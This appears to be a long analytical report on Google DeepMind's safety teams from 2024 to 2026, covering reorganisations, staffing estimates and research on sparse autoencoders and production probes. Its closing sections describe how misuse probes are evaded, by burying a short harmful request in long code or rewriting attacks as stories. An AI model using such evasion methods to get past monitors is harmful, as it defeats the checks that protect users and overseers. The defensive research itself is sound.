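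Google split up its Responsible Innovation team in January 2024. Three months later, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the company had "recently moved other responsibility teams into our central Trust and Safety team", where it was putting more money into testing AI. He did not name the teams, but Responsible Innovation was probably one of them.

There is a reasonable case for this, because Trust and Safety staff deal with harmful content and abuse across Google's products, and reviewers who sit with them should learn how things go wrong in practice. But a small governance team could lose its independence inside a large operational department. Reviewers who judge a project against a set of principles sometimes have to tell its managers not to do it at all, whereas testers usually assume the product will launch and look for faults to fix. If Google turned reviewers into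 testers, it may have caught more faults in its products while asking less often whether it should build them.

### The AI Safety and Alignment organization

In early 2024, Google DeepMind brought much of its technical safety work together in a new organization, AI Safety and Alignment. It was led by Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. According to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms Like Bias*, a brief summary of a news report, Dragan also kept running a safety laboratory at Berkeley. The new organization was to work on immediate problems, such as chatbots giving bad medical advice or amplifying bias, and it included a new AGI safety team alongside the existing Scalable Alignment group.

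By August 2024 the organization had three parts. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team included the Frontier Safety group. Gemini Safety handled safety training for the then-current Gemini models. Voices of All in Alignment worked on techniques for models whose users have different values and viewpoints.

The AGI team's leadership provided continuity with pre-merger DeepMind. Rohin Shah and Allan Dafoe, who had both led teams there, now helped lead the AGI team with Dragan and Dave Orr. Legg was the executive sponsor, a senior manager who supports a team without running it day to day. If the merger had immediately sidelined alignment research, one would expect outsiders or product managers in these posts.

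The new structure put alignment researchers and the people who made Gemini safe for customers under the same head, Dragan. The staff drew no sharp line between the two kinds of work, and several of the AGI team's projects aimed at safety methods that the team could test immediately. This arrangement made it easier to try an idea on a real model. Dragan also had to divide her attention between a model with a launch date and research that had no deadline, and a manager in that position will find it hard to protect the research every time.

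The Frontier Safety team offers some evidence that placing safety staff inside the laboratory gave them influence. This small team led the strategy for the whole company when Google adopted the Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Google runs its strongest models in many products, so the team had to deal with far more departments than its counterparts at a smaller company with one chatbot. However, the first version of the framework contained no firm commitments, so the team had influence over how Google planned to handle dangerous models but not the power to stop one.

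### Responsible AI moves towards the models

In the April 2024 memo, Pichai announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He named no team or leader, but Croak's researchers fit that description. He said this move and the earlier one to Trust and Safety would make responsibility clearer and strengthen the "feedback loop between models, products, and users".

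In the same memo, Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, so that all the most compute-intensive work would happen there. If the Responsible AI researchers had stayed in Google Research, they would have been studying large models in a division that no longer built them. Moving them alongside the model builders made the proximity prediction company policy. Pichai also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more red teaming.

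In the memo, Pichai presented the changes mainly as a way to "simplify decisions and help us work better and faster", rather than as a safety measure, and he praised the 2023 merger for speeding up Gemini. He ended by reminding employees that Google was a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". That did not forbid anyone from reporting a fault in a model. But if the formal councils only advise, staff who think a project is wrong depend partly on the kind of informal argument with colleagues and managers that Pichai was telling them to reduce.

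The clearest objections at the time were to combining AI teams in general. Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees in June 2024 and found frustration with the change, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. The interviews are weak evidence about safety staff in particular, and researchers may dislike a merger for ordinary reasons, such as getting a new boss. Another drawback, which the memo left out, is that Google had probably sent the technical researchers and the governance team to different divisions by the spring of 2024, though they had worked closely together in 2022.

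### The Gemini app joins the laboratory

In October 2024 Google moved the team behind the Gemini app into Google DeepMind. Sissie Hsiao, who ran the team, would report to Hassabis, and Pichai told staff that the change would "improve feedback loops" and get new models into the app faster, Mobile World Live reported. Google later moved the teams that serve software developers building on Gemini into Google DeepMind too.

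These were product teams, but their arrival changed the position of the safety staff already there. Until then Google DeepMind had supplied models to other parts of Google, and managers elsewhere ran the chatbot. Now Hassabis was responsible for both the models and the chatbot. If users found a dangerous fault, the people who saw the complaints and the people who could retrain the model had the same boss, which ought to have shortened the time to a fix. But Hassabis now also had to grow the app, so he was no longer in the position of a laboratory head who only supplies models and can tell an impatient product manager to wait.

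### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was handing over the daily running of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and no one received Hassabis's old title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu became responsible for Gemini's development, "Frontier AI research", and the app and developer teams.

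Jeff Dean left on the same day, after 27 years at Google. He and Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran engineer, were starting an independent public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include benefiting the public. Its aim was to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering, and Google was a founding investor.

Pichai's stated reason was that Google had to speed up its AI work and give Hassabis time to concentrate on "the future of AGI". Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted space to influence what came next. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said that the mission of building AI responsibly would not change, but that his primary focus was the "clearest possible path to delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap". He added that the laboratory had to work with "absolute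 intention and velocity". As in the 2023 announcements, the plans for speed were more specific than the promise of responsibility, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a safety team.

Google was under heavy competitive pressure at the time. Its most powerful new model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was late, and several prominent researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. An anonymous source told Reuters that co-founder Sergey Brin had addressed hundreds of employees in April and urged the laboratory to move faster (*Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle*, 2026).

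Employees and the company disagreed about what the reshuffle meant. The three DeepMind engineers who told Nolan that Google was gradually absorbing the laboratory also thought power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They thought that losing its own chief executive had made the laboratory less independent, and one said that many colleagues were upset.

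People familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that the merged laboratory had kept working on two continents since 2023, which complicated decisions and frustrated researchers on both (published in The Straits Times as *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View earlier that year, as had Sebastian Borgeaud, who led an important project on AI coding. By this account, Google was finishing the merger it had announced three years earlier.

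Google denied that power was shifting to Mountain View. Its spokesperson promised the laboratory continued autonomy and told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. Google also told Bloomberg that London remained an important hub, and it had recently unveiled a new office there.

Both sides can be right about where people work, since most of the laboratory's senior managers may well be in London while the few who direct Gemini are in California. The Gemini managers matter more for safety research because they control the model that researchers want to study and when it is released. The denial is less convincing on that narrower question, since Google itself put the head of Gemini in charge of the rest of the laboratory.

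The formal change may still have made less difference than the shocked reaction in London suggests. Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in Kavukcuoglu's hands "for a while". An engineer told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis, and Bloomberg also reported that oversight of Gemini had gradually passed to Kavukcuoglu. Another engineer had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area, although Google said he was present and often in the London office. If Hassabis was already somewhat removed from decisions about Gemini, safety staff lost less protection in August than his title implied.

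Safety researchers lost senior people they could appeal to. Hassabis had spent years trying to get independent oversight of DeepMind's technology, and a researcher who wanted to stop a launch could in principle take the case to him. As chair, he can advise Kavukcuoglu but no longer runs the laboratory. Researchers had also been able to approach Dean, though Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in June over Google's contract with the Pentagon, had tried and failed to enlist him as an ally. Free of management, Hassabis may now be able to press Pichai on the risks of AGI full time. That would help with the company's general strategy, but a safety researcher with a worrying test result needs someone who can postpone a release.

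### Ninety responsibility staff and the lobbying division

Later in August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move a team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team assessed the risks and social effects of AI. Its work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers and studying how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. The newspaper had seen an internal email and message-board discussions. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, published in the week before the move, summarizes the Journal's report.

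The transfer was part of a broader integration of DeepMind with the rest of Google, which DIGITIMES reported was planned for early September. Both accounts were published before then, so they describe the plan but not whether Google carried it out on time or what happened to the team's work afterwards.

Some members of the team thought the move would make their research less independent and leave them less able to detect threats. They expected to have less access to the work of Gemini's developers, and without it they might not know which questions to investigate. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in the laboratory, but Google refused.

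In reply, Google denied that the reshuffle would affect its safety programmes. It said that many teams across the company worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This is plausible, since two teams in different divisions might test the same model for the same fault or write conflicting rules about it. But the staff were worried about access to unreleased models, which better coordination does not provide. Google could have addressed that worry by promising that the team would see each model at the same stage as before.

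The staff's fears are predictions, and people often expect the worst from a reorganization they did not choose. But the staff know better than outsiders how they get their information, and some were worried enough to ask for different jobs. It is harder to tell why Google refused transfer requests. It may have wanted to separate these people from the developers. It may also have wanted to keep the team intact, since a team stops being useful if half its members transfer out during a move.

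The choice of global affairs is the most awkward part for Google. A separate testing department could be more independent than a team inside the laboratory, because its head would not be trying to ship Gemini. But global affairs has a different conflict of interest, because its staff present Google's case to governments, and a finding that Gemini helps people make weapons or harms their mental health would make that harder. So the team may have moved away from the developers without gaining a manager who wants to hear bad news. One possible advantage is that people who talk to regulators would learn about a danger sooner, though they might not tell the regulators.

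### The opposite of the 2024 argument

In April 2024 Pichai wanted responsible-AI staff to work close to the models. In 2026 Google moved responsibility staff away from the models so that they could work more closely with each other. Some of the 90 may have come from Google Research under the 2024 plan. If so, Google moved them into the laboratory and out again in less than two and a half years.

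Both decisions are defensible. Google had already moved some responsibility teams to Trust and Safety in early 2024, so it never had a rule of placing everyone in this field with the developers. It may have wanted to keep researchers in the laboratory and put reviewers in central departments. By 2026 Gemini was also in far more products, so staff who study its effects on the public might reasonably work for the whole company.

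That defence is more convincing for some of the team's duties than for others. Researchers can do much of their work on how teenagers talk to a chatbot after its release, but those testing for biological dangers need the model beforehand, preferably with its developers available to explain what went into its training. If working close to model building was valuable for responsible-AI researchers in 2024, it should have been at least as valuable for these testers two years later, when the models were much more capable. Google did not explain in its public reply what had changed.

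The timing suggests that the laboratory had narrowed its purpose to delivering Gemini. News of the transfer came less than a month after Kavukcuoglu took over with a promise of velocity, and soon after Google had assured Nolan that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. But there is no public evidence that Kavukcuoglu made the decision, or that anyone made it to speed up launches. A large company can take months to plan a transfer of this size, so planning may have begun under Hassabis.

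The move may also have weakened the councils. If the 90 include King's department, one of the two chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council would now work outside the laboratory whose projects the council reviewed. That could make the chair more independent, or it could lead developers to consult the council only late and briefly. Which happened would depend on whether the Launch Review forum still had to wait for the council's advice.

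### Where the alignment researchers report

The 90-person transfer did not include the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. The responsibility staff who asked to stay hoped to join research teams that Google was keeping in the laboratory.

The two groups' work overlaps. Tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers are central to the Frontier Safety Framework. Frontier Safety had developed such tests inside the AGI team, but some of the people doing this kind of testing were among the 90. If those testers now get access to models later, the alignment researchers could lose useful evidence even though they did not move themselves.

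Two Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned in September 2026. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reported that Chughtai feared AI was advancing faster than alignment research and that Engels thought advanced systems could do serious harm within five years. Their reported reasons concern the whole field and do not connect the resignations to the transfer.

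After the August changes, the alignment researchers most likely report to Kavukcuoglu, directly or through another manager, since Pichai gave him all of "Frontier AI research". Google's announcement did not mention Dragan's organization, so the exact reporting line is uncertain. If so, the executive who must deliver Gemini also decides how much computing power alignment research gets. Hassabis had the same conflict after 2023, and it grew once the app team joined him, but he also had a long record of pressing for independent oversight. Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind since its early days and may share those concerns, but in his first public statement as its head he put the Gemini roadmap first.

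## How many people work on safety

Google has never published the number of people at Google DeepMind who work on safety. The best figures for the AGI Safety and Alignment Team come from its leaders, who said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked how big the team was, Rohin Shah replied that anything between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on whom one counted. His range excluded staff who work on present-day safety or harden models against attack.

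### Working back to the merger

These growth rates imply that the team had roughly 22 to 36 people at the start of 2024 (30 and 50 divided by 1.37) and 16 to 26 at the start of 2023 (dividing again by 1.39). If the team grew evenly through 2023, it had between 17 and 29 members when Google announced the merger that April. The team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024.

The result agrees with the 2022 count by a member of the two alignment teams, which put the teams at the equivalent of 20 to 25 full-time staff. The agreement may be partly coincidental, because the counts covered different groups. The 2022 figure excluded strategy and governance, whose head, Allan Dafoe, helped lead the 2024 team.

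The calculation assumes that the growth rates hold wherever one draws the boundary. Shah calculated them for one boundary, which he called arbitrary, and expected others to give similar results. The calculation also assumes that the leaders did not count people who joined through a reorganization as growth. Suppose the team had 40 members in August 2024, which would imply about 29 in January. If five of the 11 newcomers had transferred from elsewhere in Google, the team would have grown by only 21% through hiring. This could have happened, since Google reorganized its safety teams in early 2024.

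Even with that correction, the numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the merger quickly left alignment research short of staff. The 2023 figure is the weaker evidence, since it covers almost four months before the merger and includes some hires that DeepMind had probably approved earlier. The 2024 growth was faster and came entirely after the merger.

### Estimates since August 2024

The team's leaders have not given a growth rate since then. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised jobs in every area of the team's work but did not give the team's size. A headcount would also have meant less by then, because much of the work on the Frontier Safety Framework had spread to other teams.

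An outside estimate, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), lists the equivalent of 30 full-time staff doing technical safety research at Google DeepMind and 10 working on governance. Its author called the method an intuitive guess, based on team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. One reader thought the safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author had always revised past totals for the whole field upward, and suggested that the current total might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. If that factor applied to Google DeepMind, the estimate of 30 technical staff would rise to between 45 and 60.

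This source can't show how the team grew because its model uses each organization's 2025 headcount for every year since the organization was founded. The model therefore lists 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts the safety team at under 3% of all staff at Google DeepMind, under 3% at OpenAI and under 5% at Anthropic. These are upper limits, so the true shares could be much lower. Arb's reviewers relied on public information and spent only about two hours on each entry. They named 29 people at Google DeepMind as examples, including some who work mainly on security, so a total far below 30 is unlikely.

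In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted safety staff across the industry. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compared spending on safety jobs to a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful models. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff, or about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. The summary doesn't give a separate figure for Google DeepMind or say which jobs counted as safety.

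The number of safety staff can differ by a factor of ten depending on how safety work is defined. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI. OpenAI's Zico Kolter put the number of people working on safety there at about 200, according to the live news feed *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He included people who build guardrails, write rules for the models' behaviour and investigate misuse. By Kolter's definition, a count of Google DeepMind would include Gemini Safety and the responsibility team. The responsibility team alone had about 90 people, nearly twice the top of Shah's 2024 range for the AGI team.

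| Date | Estimate for Google DeepMind | Who is counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 to 25 | Two alignment teams at pre-merger DeepMind | A member's count |
| January 2023 | 16 to 26 | AGI safety team | Calculated from the growth rates |
| January 2024 | 22 to 36 | AGI safety team | Calculated from the growth rates |
| August 2024 | 30 to 50 | AGI Safety and Alignment Team | Shah's estimate |
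| 2025 | 30, plus 10 in governance | Full-time technical safety researchers | Guess in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| 2025 | Under 3% of staff | "Safety team" | Upper limit from Arb Research |

### Growth in numbers, and in share

The merger enlarged the laboratory so much that the safety team's share of staff, roughly 2% in 2022, could fall even while the team grew. If the merged laboratory had 3,000 employees in August 2024, a safety team of 30 to 50 would have been between 1% and 1.7% of the staff, and it would have needed 60 people to return to 2%. The Gemini app team joined later in 2024 and must have lowered the share again, although its product staff had never competed with alignment researchers for the same posts.

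It is fairer to compare the safety team's growth with that of the laboratory's other technical staff. The data company Zeki estimates that research and engineering headcount at Google DeepMind has grown by about 27% a year since 2022 (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). At a steady 27%, the technical staff would have grown by a little under half between January 2023 and August 2024, while the safety team grew by about 90%. On these figures, the team's share of technical staff rose by more than a quarter over that period. If Zeki's estimate counts Brain's staff as new arrivals, it overstates hiring in the rest of the laboratory, and the safety team's share rose by even more.

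If technical staff kept growing at the same rate, the team would have needed about 38 to 64 people by August 2025 and 48 to 81 by August 2026 to keep its August 2024 share of technical staff. The outside guess of 30 for 2025 is below that year's range, and the reader's "40+" is within it. There are no official figures for these years, and guesses made by different methods can't show whether the team kept pace or fell behind.

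Some signs suggest that hiring was modest. In early 2025, Shah told applicants that the team would probably not hold another public hiring round that year. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to a summary of Shah's December interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. But research staff at those companies were growing far faster than at Google DeepMind, by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic on Zeki's figures. Google DeepMind's safety team could therefore hire much more slowly than its rivals and still grow as fast as the rest of the company.

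It is also unclear what limited the team's growth. Shah wrote in early 2025 that people were by far its biggest shortage, which could mean that managers would not approve more posts or that too few applicants were good enough. Shah also warned that a team can grow so fast that each extra person makes it less productive. In the selection process that Farquhar and Shah described in 2026, only "a very small number" of candidates reached the last stage, after several interviews.

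Shah told Wiblin that over the previous year or two, the team had come to need more people who would do the obvious thing and get it working in Gemini, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. In practice, this meant more software engineers. A larger team might therefore publish less research but get safety features to users sooner.

The team's output is a poor guide to its size because outside researchers contribute to it. By early 2025 about ten team members were doing substantial mentoring, and in the previous year they had supervised around 50 people outside the company, who produced some 25 papers. When Farquhar and Shah mention "alumni" now working at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, they appear to mean these former mentees, not researchers who had quit the team.

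### Safety researchers who left

The most significant departure in the first year was that of Geoffrey Irving, who had led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. In December 2023, eight months after the merger, he decided to join the institute that the British government had just set up to study the risks of advanced AI. He started there as a research director the following April and later became its chief scientist.

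In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says he joined the institute because he thought that technical safety research was moving too slowly, that too few people were working on coordination between AI developers and the rest of society, and that governments had a large part to play in it. He does not mention the merger, Gemini or any dispute with Google. He does say that the institute was the first place he had worked where everyone took AI seriously and was trying to make the world better, which may be a faint criticism of his previous employers.

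Irving no longer believes that most of the safety research he wanted to do belongs inside a company like DeepMind. He thought so when he left, because the company had the best models and the most computing power, and he saw his move as giving up technical research to advise on policy. "This was a bad take!" he now writes. Some experiments need a company's resources, such as training at full scale or complete access to the inner workings of the strongest models. But researchers who spend their days on these experiments can come to believe they matter most. Irving blames this habit, along with culture and some groupthink, for keeping company safety teams within a fairly narrow set of strategies.

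This is a real objection to the proximity prediction, even though it comes from someone with no evident quarrel with DeepMind. Access to Gemini makes some research possible, but it may also draw people away from ideas that don't need Gemini. Irving explained in an interview with Reed (2026) that he left the institute that year, for family reasons, to found a non-profit, Resolution. It will pursue a range of neglected approaches to alignment. Shah draws a different conclusion from the same facts. He thinks company safety teams probably have more influence than anyone else on which technical measures are actually used to make AI systems safe.

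Alex Turner resigned in June 2026 over the Pentagon contract, and Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels followed in September with warnings about AI in general. If all three belonged to a team of 50, it lost 6% of its members in about four months, or 10% if the team had only 30. That isn't extraordinary in an industry where companies constantly hire each other's staff. But these are only the public departures, and the true number is probably higher because people who leave for better pay seldom announce it.

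Senior staff mostly stayed, at least until the end of 2025. Of the five people who stood out in the alignment team's March 2023 slides, Arb Research still listed Victoria Krakovna, Shah, Dafoe and Mary Phuong at Google DeepMind nearly three years later. Only Irving had left. Some researchers had also left before the merger, including Jan Leike, who moved to OpenAI. Five people are a very small sample, but if product pressure had made the work intolerable for experienced alignment researchers, more of the five would probably have left.

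### The wider loss of researchers

Researchers in general were leaving Google DeepMind much more often by 2026. According to Zeki, about 12 people joined the laboratory for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two did in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

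Zeki built these figures from public information on 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, several kinds of engineer and similar technical staff, but not managers, executives or interns. It may have missed people who say little about themselves online. The comparison starts in the second quarter of 2023, when the merger happened, so the ratio of 12 would be too high if Zeki treated staff from Brain as new arrivals. It ends in the third quarter of 2026, but Zeki compiled its data in August, before that quarter was over. The drop is large enough that neither problem is likely to explain all of it.

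The data do not separate safety staff from other employees. Safety staff are a small fraction of the people counted, and their departures could have followed a very different pattern. The two-to-one ratio also means that the laboratory was still growing.

Three current and two former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. One former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the laboratory had tightened its publishing rules as its position worsened, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

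The AlphaFold group is an example of Google DeepMind moving researchers to other work. By August 2026, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left. The Financial Times had reported in July that the company had reassigned most of the authors during the previous year, some to Gemini and others to scientific projects such as nuclear fusion. They were among the company's most celebrated researchers, and one had shared a Nobel Prize for the work. There is no public record of a comparable break-up of the alignment group, which was still recruiting that summer.

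### Computing power and money

The most important missing number is the share of computing power that Google DeepMind gives to safety research. Google has not published this share for any year, before or after the merger. Modern alignment experiments often involve training or repeatedly running large models, so a team with many researchers but few chips can run only some of the experiments it wants to.

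The only public indications of the team's access to computing power come from the team itself. Shah wrote in early 2025 that none of its projects was short of computing power and that he did not expect this to change. He estimated that a modest percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing power. In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah again listed substantial computing power among the reasons to join.

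Both statements were addressed to job applicants, so they were unlikely to dwell on shortages, but they are specific enough to count against the claim that Gemini was leaving the team badly short of chips in early 2025. They can't show how the team's allocation affected its choice of projects. Researchers tend to propose experiments they expect to be able to run, so a team that had never been offered enough chips to train several large models from scratch, each with a different safety method, might not consider itself short of chips.

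Google does not publish a budget for the team either. Arb Research puts DeepMind's reported spending in 2024 at £1.3 billion, but that figure leaves out most of the real cost, including the computing power for Gemini, and doesn't separate out safety. Shah once offered a rough comparison with Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder of AI safety research. Counting only technical work on AGI safety, he was unsure whether Open Philanthropy had spent more on grants than Google had on its team.

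## What the safety researchers work on

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team's research changed as the team grew. By July 2026, the team wanted more of its methods used in the models Google releases. Most of what outsiders know about this change comes from the team's own accounts, written in August 2024 and July 2026, and from the underlying papers.

### The agenda in 2024 and in 2026

In August 2024 the team's leaders named three "big bets" of the previous year and a half. One was amplified oversight, which means helping people judge AI systems more capable than themselves, ideally as well as they could if they understood every reason behind an answer. The others were interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and frontier safety. All three continued work that DeepMind had begun before the merger.

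A reader suggested that the team concentrate on attacking current models and training them to resist, since Google had the models and chips for it. Shah disagreed, replying that most of the work that makes a product safe in practice has little to do with the problems AGI safety researchers study, especially misalignment. He guessed that working only on safety practices the team could test right away would slow its research about tenfold. He still wanted to do some of this work, because working with real models reveals problems nobody would have thought of and because the team would one day have to put its research into practice. But he wrote that it should not be the team's main work, "at least while models are still not that capable".

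The emphasis had begun to shift by early 2025, when Google DeepMind told job candidates that putting AGI safety measures into practice there was especially important because the lab was one of the most likely places to develop AGI. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team was "fully in the midgame" and now focused more on "landing things in production". The team had a new research area called Deep Alignment. Its members look for projects likely to carry over to future AI systems, then work with Gemini's developers to get them into the product.

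The team's reasons are the same as those behind the proximity prediction: current models probably resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, today's training choices may persist in later models, and a near-future Gemini may do that research itself. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers wrote that they were unsure when AGI would arrive, but thought two to five years likely enough that they particularly valued work that would be useful within that time.

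The team has also made the monitoring and control of AI agents one of its main areas of work.

### Why the team gave up on sparse autoencoders

The change is clearest in interpretability, because the researchers published the results that led to it. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognize. The model seems to spread each concept over many numbers and to store more concepts than the list has numbers.

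A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network designed to untangle this. It turns the list of activations into a much longer list (about 131,000 entries in some of the team's experiments) in which nearly every entry is zero, then uses the nonzero entries to approximate the original activations. This can be written as x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where x is the original list, b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern and each a is how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately and penalizes it for using many patterns at once. Researchers hope this penalty will lead it to learn patterns people can name, such as "legal contract" or "insult", so that they might be able to look for deception by checking a list of patterns.

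The team spent much of 2024 on this method, designing better autoencoders and releasing Gemma Scope, a large set of them for two of Google's small open models. It judged its progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activations with a given number of patterns. The researchers later considered this a tactical error, because they could learn little about the tool's practical uses from a reconstruction error that was lower but still substantial.

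In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests inside a jailbreak, a wording that tricks a model into complying. Others only looked harmful, for example because they asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The researchers expected autoencoders to do well because they thought a classifier limited to a few clear concepts would be less likely to depend on accidental features of the training prompts.

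They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that used a single autoencoder entry couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

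The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in the datasets. One of the features most useful for telling the datasets apart responded to question marks, which showed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this clue and others like it before the final comparison, which probably improved the probe's performance.

Smith and colleagues did not think this one result justified a change of direction. It concerned a single task on a fairly small model, and "harmful intent" may not be the sort of concept that breaks down into a few simple parts. But other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched the apparent advantages of autoencoders with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* described the results as substantially more negative than those the same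 group had posted a few months earlier. Two of the five authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, belonged to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, so this was not an independent check. Researchers outside the company had also reported disappointing results when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic, however, had found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biological misuse.

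The team moved most of its effort elsewhere. Nanda, its leader, told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field, in which researchers would understand a model's thinking deeply and reliably, was probably dead. The researchers now start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method first and build something more elaborate only if that fails. They still use autoencoders to explore a model when they don't yet know what they're looking for.

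### How probes got into Gemini

Smith and colleagues had included the linear probe only for comparison, and its success surprised them. They suggested that developers could use probes to monitor for unsafe behaviour, since running them takes little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work needed to do this for one kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks.

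Probes are attractive because they add little to the cost of running the service. A probe uses activations that Gemini has to compute anyway, so it requires only a little extra arithmetic. Google could instead have a second language model read every prompt, but this might double the cost if that model were as capable as Gemini.

Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and a short harmful request can be hard to detect in one that long. A simple linear probe scores each token and takes the average. If an attacker puts a 100-token request inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary computer code, the request makes up about 0.01% of the average, too little for the probe to detect. Keeping only the highest scores from anywhere in the prompt would help, but a long, harmless prompt would then have hundreds of thousands of chances to set off a false alarm. As a compromise, the researchers'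 probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a short request stands out but one odd word usually doesn't.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks missed when rewritten as stories | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
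| Probe keeping only the highest scores (20-part version) | 0% | 82.1% | 38.5% | 38.1% |
| Chosen probe, best run of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

Training an ordinary probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it cost 22 times as much and the activations did not fit in the chips' memory.

The best arrangement used the probe for clear cases and sent doubtful ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast version of Gemini. Sending Flash about 8% of prompts produced a lower error than either tool alone, and one such combination beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now uses in the public versions of Gemini.

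The last column of the table depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. The researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That is sensible for a service whose users are nearly all harmless, but it means the research result depends on a product decision. A government worried about a single catastrophic attack might choose different weights and perhaps a different probe.

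The probes are also weak against deliberate attempts to evade them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who keep adapting.

This episode is good evidence for the proximity prediction. Linear probes had looked nearly perfect in the earlier test, and only testing on prompts like those in Gemini's real traffic revealed that the simplest kind misses almost every attack hidden in a long document. Researchers who had never had to defend such a service might not have checked for this. But these probes are meant to detect bad intentions in the user, and their success doesn't show that the technique will expose bad intentions in an AI system.

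### One model with a hundred requirements

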